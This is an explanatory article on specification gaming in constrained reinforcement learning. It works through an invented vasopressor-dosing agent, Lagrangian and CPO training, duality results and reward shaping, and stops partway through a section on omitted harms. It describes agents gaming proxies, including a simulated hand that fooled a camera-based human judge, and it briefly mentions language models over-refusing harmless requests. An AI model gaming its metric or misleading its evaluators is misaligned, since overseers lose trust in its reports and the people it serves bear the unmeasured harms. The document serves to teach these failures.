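# Specification gaming of a single safety metric in constrained reinforcement learning

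## Reinforcement learning, safety costs and specification gaming

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. When mistakes could hurt someone, engineers often choose one measurable harm as a safety metric and either subtract points each time it occurs or limit how much of it they will accept. The agent can then keep that harm low while causing other harms that the metric doesn't count, which researchers call specification gaming. This can happen whenever a single number is used to measure safety, whether the agent doses drugs or answers questions.

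Intensive care patients with acute hypotension, dangerously low blood pressure, often receive vasopressors, drugs that raise the pressure. Suppose engineers train an agent to set the dose every hour. The agent loses one point for each hour in which the patient's mean arterial pressure falls below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), a common clinical threshold, and nothing else affects the score. A larger dose makes a fall below 65 less likely. If a moderate dose leaves the pressure too low in five hours out of a hundred, and the maximum dose in only one, the maximum dose scores four points higher over those hundred hours.

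Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) note in *MedGym*, a benchmark of simulated patients for testing treatment agents, that too much vasopressor may harm the patient. It reduces blood flow to the gut and raises lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. Their reward for hypotension is flat for blood pressures between 65 and 80 mmHg and falls on both sides, and a separate term penalizes the dose. They made the reward flat in that range because one that always rose with blood pressure would allow the maximum dose to be optimal.

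### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each step *t*, the hypotension agent receives a state, *s<sub>t</sub>*, the information it can use to choose a dose. The dose it gives is its action, *a<sub>t</sub>*. The patient's condition then changes, partly because of the drug and partly by chance, and the agent receives a single number as its reward, *r*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*). The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

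Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, trained an agent on the records of tens of thousands of major operations. The agent's state has 17 features, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and the total amounts of drug and fluid the patient has received. Every 15 minutes during surgery, the agent recommends one of 25 actions, each combining one of five vasopressor levels with one of five intravenous fluid levels.

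Training aims at the total reward over time and not at the next reward alone. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the usual definition of the expected return:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼<sub>π</sub> stands for the average under policy π over different patients, different responses to the drug, and any randomness in the policy itself. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and hourly steps, a reward 48 hours away counts about 62 per cent as much as an immediate one.

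### Costs, limits and the constrained Markov decision process

In the opening example, harm was part of the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for separating them in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their scheme, the environment produces a cost *c*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*) alongside the reward at each step, which measures harm according to the safety metric. For the hypotension agent, the cost could be 1 in any hour with pressure below 65 and 0 otherwise.

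A designer can use the safety cost *c* in two ways. The first is a fixed penalty, which multiplies the cost by a constant weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward, so that the agent maximises *r* − λ*c*. Ray and colleagues object that a designer can't tell before training what level of safety a given weight will produce. A weight that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, and one that is too large may stop it from learning anything.

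A designer can set the acceptable amount of harm directly instead of fixing a penalty for it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for constrained reinforcement learning, illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Reckless driving can be profitable if the designer fixes the fine and trips pay well enough. If the designer instead fixes the acceptable collision rate, training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

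The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the loop above, with the condition that the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next. The constrained kind adds a cost and a cost limit *d*. In the form that Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use for diabetes treatment, the problem is to find the policy that solves

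$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that the limit *d* has to be on the same scale as the discounted sum, although many test tasks state it as a plain total per episode. Suppose the hypotension agent treats each patient for 48 hours, and its designers will accept low pressure for 5 per cent of that time, a plain total of 2.4 hours. With γ = 0.99, the discount weights over 48 hours add up to about 38.3, so if the hours of low pressure are spread evenly over the stay, the matching *d* is about 1.9.

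The limit also applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it while some patients spend far more than 5 per cent of their time with low blood pressure, provided others spend less. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with a stricter requirement that the cost stay under a bound at every step, which suits cases such as a robot arm whose motor can be ruined by one overload. Under either requirement, a harm that appears in neither *r* nor *c* does not affect which policy is ranked best. Gut damage is such a harm in the hypotension example, because the designers care about it but neither *r* nor *c* includes it.

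### Specification gaming, and two failures it is easy to confuse

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, a simulated robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking anything.

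The definition of specification gaming does not require cunning. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, which found a high score as it should. They add that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a specification that looked adequate for one agent can fail with a stronger one.

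They also concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, from the flipped block to the celebrated Move 37 that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, and that no objective test separates the bad ones from the good. In medicine, an agent that gives more drug than doctors usually do might be gaming its metric, or it might have found a better treatment. Calling it gaming requires an account of what the designer wanted that doesn't depend on the score.

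An agent constrained by a safety metric can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can break the limit, keep to the limit but cause a harm the metric omits, or appear to keep to the limit only because the metric measures the situation incorrectly. The invented figures below show how the three would differ for the hypotension agent, whose designers allow low blood pressure in 5 per cent of hours.

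| Failure | Low pressure, as recorded | Low pressure, in fact | Harm outside the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated limit | 9% of hours | 9% of hours | None |
| Omitted harm | 2% of hours | 2% of hours | Gut damage from excess drug |
| Misread metric | 2% of hours | 9% of hours | None |

An agent that violates its limit is not gaming the specification, because it has failed even the literal objective. Violations can happen because training stopped too early or because conditions changed afterwards. Kwon and colleagues study the second case and find that agents that stayed within their limits on their training patients often violated safety requirements on new patients. Anyone who keeps recording the metric will see these violations.

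When the cost function omits a harm, the recorded cost does not reveal it, because the figure can be correct and within the limit while the harm occurs. Krakovna and colleagues describe how easily such omissions happen in the Lego task, where a full specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up. If a designer leaves out one such condition, more outcomes satisfy the specification than the designer intended.

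With a misread metric, the designers count the right harm, but the measurement does not match it. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object using the judgements of a person watching on camera. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it were grasping. A blood pressure cuff that reads ten points too high would create the same problem for the hypotension agent, because a patient at 58 would register as 68 and incur no cost. The problem also arises when the metric is a trained model, such as a classifier that marks harmful text, and the model is wrong.

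*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer wrote down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). When a system violates a limit, the revealed specification differs from the design specification. In the other two failures, the system does what the designer wrote, but the design specification differs from the ideal specification.

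The distinction matters in practice because the problems need different repairs. Stricter enforcement makes sense when the agent violates a limit, but it would worsen the omitted harm in the table. Cutting the allowance from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would push the agent towards even larger doses, which would cause more gut damage. Stricter enforcement would not correct a faulty cuff either.

### Why designers settle for one metric

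Mathematically, a CMDP can have any number of costs, each with its own limit. Designers who use only one, or very few, do so for practical reasons.

Some harms are much easier to measure than others. Intensive care staff record vital signs such as blood pressure far more often than laboratory values such as lactate, one of the signs of too much vasopressor. Wang and colleagues had to fill the gaps in their hospital data by carrying earlier readings forward. A designer who wants a safety cost at every time step will naturally base it on blood pressure.

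A single threshold is also easy to audit. Adiyeke and colleagues cite expert groups that recommend, on evidence of moderate quality, keeping mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg during surgery, so a hospital can defend the number and an inspector can check records against it. OpenAI expected that measures of this kind might one day enter developers' own assessments and government safety standards. Yes-or-no costs are the easiest to interpret. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the cost is 1 if a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, dividing the limit by the sum of the discount weights turns it into a plain rate. A doctor can then question the limit of 1.9 above as a rate of 5 per cent.

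Penalties also have to be tuned. Each one needs its own weight, and the weights interact. Roy and colleagues set out to try seven values for each weight in a navigation task, which meant 7 training runs to discourage one behaviour, 49 for two and 343 for three. Limits spare the designer that search, which is much of their appeal, but someone still has to define every cost and justify every threshold.

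Rudner and Toner make the more general point that designers of machine learning systems have to write down a simplified proxy for what they want, and that good proxies get harder to find as tasks get more complex. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints only move this problem from the reward to the cost, since engineers can leave a harm out of either. They reply that people can teach a machine a cost function from human judgements just as they can a reward, and that "don'ts" may carry over between tasks better than "do's" (a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building). This is a fair argument for keeping costs separate, but it does not show that the list of costs will be complete, and an agent can game a safety metric when the list leaves out a harm.

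### Overtreatment and undertreatment as mirror images

Overtreatment is more intervention than serves the patient's interest, and undertreatment is less. A dose above what doctors usually give is therefore not necessarily overtreatment. Most drugs can do harm when the dose is too high or too low, so a safety metric that counts only one of these harms pushes treatment toward the other.

A toy calculation shows this. Let the dose *a* run from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). Suppose that the harm of giving too little is (1 − *a*)² and the harm of giving too much is *a*². Their sum is smallest at *a* = ½. For the same patient and drug, the best score is at *a* = 1 if the designers count only the harm of giving too little, and at *a* = 0 if they count only the harm of giving too much.

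Heparin is a drug that prevents blood clots, but an overdose risks bleeding and an underdose risks clots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019), a survey, describes an agent whose designers addressed both risks by rewarding it for keeping the patient's clotting time inside a therapeutic window and reducing the reward as the time moved out of the window. A metric that counted only one of these risks would favour doses that increase the other.

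Insulin lowers the quantity that doctors monitor, whereas a vasopressor raises it. Low blood sugar is the sign of too much insulin, so an agent penalized only for low readings has an incentive to withhold the drug. Kwon and colleagues penalize low blood sugar more heavily than high because they consider it the more acute danger, but they penalize both. Unequal weights can be medically sound, but giving one side no weight leaves the agent with no penalty for errors in that direction.

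Language models can fail in the same way. If the safety metric counts only harmful answers, a refusal never counts as harm, and the model can learn to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) unless the reward for helpfulness is large enough to prevent it.

However, a one-sided penalty does not by itself determine how an agent behaves. Adiyeke and colleagues' operating-theatre agent loses 1.75 points whenever the patient's blood pressure is too low and nothing directly when it is too high. This resembles the opening example, but the agent also gains 15 points if the patient avoids kidney injury in the three days after surgery and loses 15 if the patient does not. On average, it recommended less vasopressor and less fluid than the physicians had given.

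## How a penalty or a limit on one safety metric shapes a policy

After choosing a safety metric, a designer must also set the weight of a penalty or the level of a limit. This setting determines how much measured harm the agent removes and how much unmeasured harm it causes in the process. An invented example, small enough to solve by hand, shows how.

Suppose an agent gives each patient a single vasopressor dose of 0 to 4 units. The chance of an episode of low blood pressure is 0.40 with no drug and halves with each unit. Each unit also takes staff effort, counted as 0.02, and the agent's reward is minus the total effort. The drug also damages the gut, slightly at low doses and badly at high ones, and this damage is again the omitted harm. All the harms are on one scale, on which an episode of low blood pressure counts as 1.

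The designer's score in the table is the reward minus a penalty for low pressure, weighted at 1. The true value also subtracts the harm from the drug. All the figures are invented.

| Dose | Chance of low pressure | Effort cost | Omitted drug harm | Designer's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
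| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.105 | −0.405 |

The agent gives dose 4, which has the highest score, but the true value of that dose is −0.405, slightly worse than giving no drug. The best dose is 2, with a true value of −0.20. The score includes low blood pressure at its true weight of 1. It is wrong because it omits a second harm that grows as the harm from low blood pressure shrinks.

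### A penalty pays for every further reduction

Comparing neighbouring rows shows how the penalty weight λ sets the dose. Moving from dose 3 to dose 4 lowers the chance of low pressure by 0.025 and adds 0.02 in effort, so it improves the score when λ × 0.025 exceeds 0.02, or when λ is above 0.8. The same calculation gives weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for the earlier switches. Making low pressure rarer always reduces the penalty, however rare it already is, so the agent keeps raising the dose, without counting harm from the drug, until the next reduction in the penalty is smaller than the added effort.

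With a weight of 0.3, the agent would choose dose 2, which is the best dose. But 0.3 understates the harm of low pressure by 70 per cent, and it works only because this error happens to offset the missing drug harm. If the drug were harmless, dose 4 would be best, and the agent would choose it with a weight of 1. If the drug were three times as harmful as in the table, dose 1 would be best, and an agent with a weight of 0.3 would overtreat. So the designer can't work out a good weight from the harm of low pressure alone.

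In practice, policies are also sensitive to the penalty weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost for leaving a safe region narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned reward but incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. The second failure was at least easy to notice because the lost reward was recorded, whereas gut damage in the dosing example would not be.

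A penalty can also keep pushing a policy to reduce its cost when that cost is already well below an acceptable level. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey warn in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this incentive can overshadow the reward. They give the hypothetical example of a robot that detours so widely around a pond that it never reaches its goal. Their method still rewards the agent for staying below the limit, but the bonus soon levels off as the cost falls further.

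The opposite problem arises when the metric has stopped changing. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars whose thickness it could not observe. The collision penalty was the same whether the arm passed one millimetre from a pillar or a hundred, so the arm took short paths with a minimum clearance of 9.6 mm, and it hit the pillars when Hao thickened them. Making the penalty 25 to 50 times heavier produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. Adding a term that penalised closeness produced a margin of 47.9 mm and made the path about 19 per cent longer. A heavier weight only multiplies differences in the metric, and the collision metric is the same for every path that avoids the pillars, just as the dosing metric is the same for a healthy gut and a damaged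 one.

### A limit stops paying once the agent meets it

If the designer replaces the penalty with a cost limit, which is the highest acceptable chance of low pressure, the agent chooses the dose that takes the least effort within that limit. With a limit of 0.10, doses 2, 3 and 4 qualify, so the agent chooses dose 2. Dose 3 would halve the chance of low pressure again, but the agent would gain nothing from the reduction. With a limit of 0.025, only dose 4 qualifies.

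A limit of 0.15 falls between two rows. Dose 2 stays below it, but the agent can reduce the average effort from 0.04 to 0.03 by tossing a coin for each patient to choose between dose 1 and dose 2. The average chance of low pressure is then exactly 0.15. At a penalty weight of 0.2, these two doses tie with a score of −0.06 each.

| Dose | Penalty weights that select it | Cost limit that selects it | True value |
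|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.1 | 0.40 or higher | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| 4 | above 0.8 | 0.025 | −0.405 |

An advantage of the limit here is that setting it at 0.10 produces dose 2 even if the designer has misjudged the harm of low pressure, and the agent has no reason to give a higher dose. But because drug and staff time cost something, the agent uses the whole allowance, and a limit of 0.40 would leave every patient untreated. Tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.025 makes it four times stricter but roughly doubles the total harm. As with the weight, the right limit depends on the harm the drug does, which the metric doesn't measure.

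### Training with a weight that moves

The agent in the example could read the answer off a table. A real agent has to learn from experience what its actions cost, and the usual way to make it respect a limit is the Lagrangian method. OpenAI's self-driving car, whose fine for collisions changed until it met the acceptable rate, was an example. The method combines the reward, the limit *d* and an adjustable weight λ in one expression, the Lagrangian:

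$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here *J<sub>r</sub>*(π) is the expected return as before, and *J<sub>c</sub>*(π) is the expected total cost. Training alternates between two steps:

1. **Policy step.** Hold λ still and improve the policy on the reward *r* − λ*c*, exactly as for a fixed penalty.
2. **Weight step.** Measure the policy's cost and change λ in proportion to the excess over the limit, λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J<sub>c</sub>*(π) − *d*)), where the step size η sets how fast the weight moves.

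The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight, or multiplier, as a learned price of violation. The multiplier rises while the cost is over budget and can fall once the policy is safely under it. When the multiplier is zero, the agent maximises only its reward.

In the dosing example with a limit of 0.10, a step size of 0.6 and a starting weight of 0, training finds a suitable weight in three rounds. The agent first gives no drug, the chance of low pressure is 0.40, and the weight rises by 0.6 × 0.30 to 0.18. At that weight the agent gives dose 1. The chance of low pressure is still 0.10 over the limit, so the weight rises to 0.24. The agent then gives dose 2, which meets the limit exactly, so the weight and the dose stop changing.

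With a limit of 0.15, it never settles:

| Round | Weight λ | Dose | Chance of low pressure | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.03 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

From round 3 onwards, the agent switches between doses 1 and 2 indefinitely. The chance of low pressure averages 0.15 over those rounds, which is the limit the designer set, but in each round it is either above or below that limit. An engineer who stops training after round 5 deploys a policy that breaks the limit, while stopping after round 6 gives a policy that uses more drug than the limit requires.

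Real training is even rougher because each policy step makes only a partial improvement and the engineers have to estimate the cost from a sample of episodes. If the weight rises too slowly, the policy stays over the limit for a long time. A cautious designer might start with a high weight instead, but in the dosing example with a limit of 0.10, a starting weight of 10 would keep the agent at dose 4 for more than 200 rounds before the weight fell far enough for the dose to change. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting weight of 1,000 in their simplest environments and found that it kept the agent within the limit but could substantially reduce the reward.

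Several groups have changed how the weight is updated to damp these swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) used a standard technique from control engineering to make the weight respond to how fast the cost is changing as well as how far it exceeds the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the earlier updates are special cases of its own update. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the Lagrangian being linear in λ for a fixed policy, which makes the exact best response switch abruptly between the lowest and highest weights allowed. Adding a quadratic term makes the response gradual, and a simple version keeps the weight at zero until the average cost exceeds the limit.

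### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues proposed a different method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates the weight at every update. The agent first collects episodes with its current policy and estimates how small changes to that policy would affect the reward and the cost. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. The policies must stay close because the predictions are reliable only for small changes. Before updating, the agent shrinks the step if the sampled data suggest that it would break either condition. If the policy is already so far over the limit that no nearby policy would comply, the update ignores the reward and only reduces the cost.

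The theory allows a small violation at each update. If the old policy and the new one differ by at most δ on a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), then the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε measures how much the new policy's choices would change the expected cost in the worst state. With γ = 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the numerator by 10,000, so the guarantee is much looser than the method's behaviour in practice.

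In the experiments, CPO drove the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while a Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected along the way. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) notes that CPO's sampling and approximation errors can push the policy over the limit and require recovery steps that don't always work. The paper's alternative first calculates the best nearby policy, ignoring what the neural network can represent, and then fits the network to that policy. Like a Lagrangian method, it weights the cost, raising the weight when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise.

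These methods differ in how quickly and steadily they reach the limit. Neither speed nor steadiness protects against a harm that the metric omits. With a limit of 0.025 in the dosing example, the most accurate method is the one that most reliably delivers dose 4.

### Whether a fixed weight can stand in for a limit

In the second dosing table, every limit that selects a single dose has a matching range of weights. Two theoretical results seem to conflict on whether a designer can always find a fixed weight that has the same effect as a given limit.

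Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, start from the best value of the Lagrangian at each weight, called the dual function:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi \Big[J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)\Big]$$

A policy that meets the limit has *J<sub>c</sub>*(π) ≤ *d*, so the subtracted term is never positive and the bracket is at least as large as the policy's return. *D*(λ) is therefore at least the best return available within the limit, for any weight. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of *D*(λ) and that best return. In many optimisation problems the gap is positive, and then no weight reproduces the constrained optimum. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its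 limit.

The dosing example with a limit of 0.15 shows why. The best return within the limit is −0.03, from the coin toss between doses 1 and 2. At a weight of 0.2, both doses score −0.06, and adding back λ*d* = 0.03 gives *D* = −0.03, so there is no gap. If the agent had to give every patient the same dose, its best return would be −0.04, from dose 2, and the gap would be 0.01. The proof also relies on mixing. For any two policies, a third visits each state and action as often as a mixture of the two would, so its reward and cost lie on the straight line between theirs. The curve of best reward against allowed cost is therefore concave, so at every point, a line with some weight as its slope touches the curve without crossing it.

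*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task that no fixed weighting solves. An agent moves between three places, *R*<sub>0</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>. From *R*<sub>0</sub> it must go to one of the other two, and from either of those it can stay or return to *R*<sub>0</sub>. It must spend at least a third of its time at *R*<sub>1</sub> and at least a third at *R*<sub>2</sub>, and otherwise as much time as possible at *R*<sub>0</sub>. The agent can easily solve this by choosing at random between the two permitted moves each time, which gives each place exactly a third of its time.

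A designer could replace the two requirements with bonuses λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> for each step at *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>, where a step at *R*<sub>0</sub> earns 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to *R*<sub>0</sub> whenever it can and spends half its time there. If λ<sub>1</sub> is above 1 and larger than λ<sub>2</sub>, the agent goes to *R*<sub>1</sub> and never leaves, and likewise for *R*<sub>2</sub>. If both bonuses are exactly 1, every step earns the same, so the desired policy earns no more than any other.

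Paternain and colleagues showed that the best weight gives the right value. This is compatible with the result of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, who showed that the best weight need not reveal the right policy. They prove that the constrained optimum is always among the policies that do best at that weight, but others may tie with it, and some of those break the limit. In the dosing example, at a weight of 0.2, giving everyone dose 1, giving everyone dose 2 and any mixture of the two all score −0.06, but only the half-and-half mixture solves the problem with a limit of 0.15.

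Ties like this are probably common. A problem without a limit always has an optimal deterministic policy, but problems with limits often need a random one. When they do, a deterministic policy must tie with the random one at the best weight. In the dosing example, a limit of 0.10 avoids the tie, because any weight strictly between 0.2 and 0.4 gives only dose 2.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by having the agent keep updating the weight after training. The agent receives the current weight as part of its state and learns a good policy for every weight. As the weight changes, the agent alternates between policies, as the dosing agent did from round 3 onwards, and they prove that its long-run averages meet the requirements. An agent still learning in the ordinary Lagrangian way switches more slowly. In one of their runs, the weight passed the switching point at around 382,000 rollouts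 (short trial runs), and the policy switched at around 390,000.

This may not be enough in safety-critical work, because the policy in use at any given moment may break the limit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, make a similar criticism of guarantees for Lagrangian training, which usually apply to a random choice among all the policies produced during training, not to the final one. They add a bonus for randomness, which breaks ties and leaves one best policy for each weight. In the dosing example, a small bonus at a weight of 0.2 would give doses 1 and 2 equal probability, with a little left for the others. Lu and colleagues prove that their method converges on a single policy that engineers can deploy, and that longer training can make the error in reward and constraint as small as they like.

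### Why potential-based shaping is harmless and a safety penalty is not

Engineers adjust rewards to speed up learning as well as to improve safety. An agent that earns its reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so they add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The added rewards can lead the agent away from the original goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

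Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds γΦ(*s<sub>t+1</sub>*) − Φ(*s<sub>t</sub>*) to the reward at each step. Over an endless run, the additions to the discounted return are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

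The sum telescopes because each potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next, leaving only the first. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Achiam and colleagues derive the same identity in their appendix. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states that this requires the task either to run forever or to end in a state that the agent can't leave. If an episode stops at step *T* instead, a term γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s<sub>T</sub>*) remains, which can depend on the policy.

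Safety penalties add up over an episode instead of cancelling as shaping terms do. Suppose two patients arrive with low blood pressure, and one recovers after an hour and the other after ten. Let the potential be −1 while pressure is low and 0 otherwise, including at discharge, and set γ = 1 for simplicity. Shaping adds 1 point for each patient, at the moment of recovery. A penalty of weight 1 subtracts 1 point for the first patient and 10 for the second. In the dosing example, which has only one decision, shaping would add the same number to all five rows, while the penalty subtracts 0.40 from the row for dose 0 and only 0.025 from the row for dose 4.

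So a designer can't use the shaping theorem to make a safety penalty harmless, because a penalty in potential form would leave the best policy as unsafe as it was before. To make the best policy safer, the penalty has to change the ranking of policies, and Hao says the closeness term for the robot arm works by changing the best policy. But changing the ranking can also make the policy worse, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) makes the general point that arbitrary changes to a reward may lead an agent to hack it, harming the original task.

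### The case for constraints, and what it leaves open

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) urges deep learning researchers to use constraints instead of fixed penalties, arguing that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable.

There may be no penalty weight that works. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, the task is to minimize cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit. For a limit of 0.5, the answer is *x* ≈ 0.52, where cos *x* ≈ 0.87. But a penalty on sin *x* with a weight below 1 always leads to *x* = π/2, which breaks the limit, and a weight above 1 always leads to *x* = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos *x* larger than it needs to be. A Lagrangian method with damped updates found the right answer at every limit they tried.

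This argument is weaker in reinforcement learning, where a policy may randomise. Tossing a coin to choose between *x* = 0 and *x* = π/2 gives an average of 0.5 for both sine and cosine, which satisfies the limit on average and beats 0.87. Paternain and colleagues' theorem relies on such mixtures. The problem of ties remains, as does the question of whether anyone would accept a coin toss as safe when one of its two outcomes breaks the limit.

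The second reason is that tuning a weight takes repeated training runs. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find a weight that removed about half of a neural network's parameters. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit that target, but the Lagrangian method did with 15 of the same 20 values as its step size. It reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues admit that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. They argue, however, that a badly chosen weight means solving the wrong problem, whereas a badly chosen step size only means solving the right problem poorly.

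Their third reason is accountability. A limit is easy to audit, and anyone who relaxes it has visibly changed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. A developer who wants a language model to give no unsafe answers could end up with one that gives a few and is slightly more helpful, without anyone having stated that tradeoff.

These are good reasons to prefer a limit when the metric captures what matters. But the experiments measure success by whether training reaches the stated level, so they can't show whether the level was wise or the metric complete. In the dosing example, training would reach a limit of 0.025 without a search for weights, and an inspector could confirm it from the records, but patients would be slightly worse off than with no drug at all.

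Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties may suit "proxy quantities for which no clear threshold is available". Many safety metrics are proxies of this sort. The 65 mmHg threshold defines low blood pressure, but it doesn't settle how often doctors should tolerate low pressure to spare patients a larger dose. An experienced clinician might correctly answer 10 per cent, because the clinician has seen what the drug does at high doses and accounts for it. A limit chosen that way partly reflects the harm of high doses, which the blood pressure metric omits, but it stops doing so once someone tightens it by looking at blood pressure alone.

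## Harms the metric leaves out or averages away

The invented dosing agent damaged patients' guts because its score didn't include that damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. If the things people value all draw on one limited resource, an agent that fully optimises a score covering only some of them will drive the others as low as they can go.

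### What happens to whatever the score omits

The model has a person and a robot. The person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off whenever any of them rises. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, so only some combinations are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world step by step to raise a score, called the proxy utility, that depends on only some of the attributes.

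Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers base the score on revenue and engagement alone.

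In their simulation, the true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The table shows four points on such a path, where no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late in training | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
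| Highest score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

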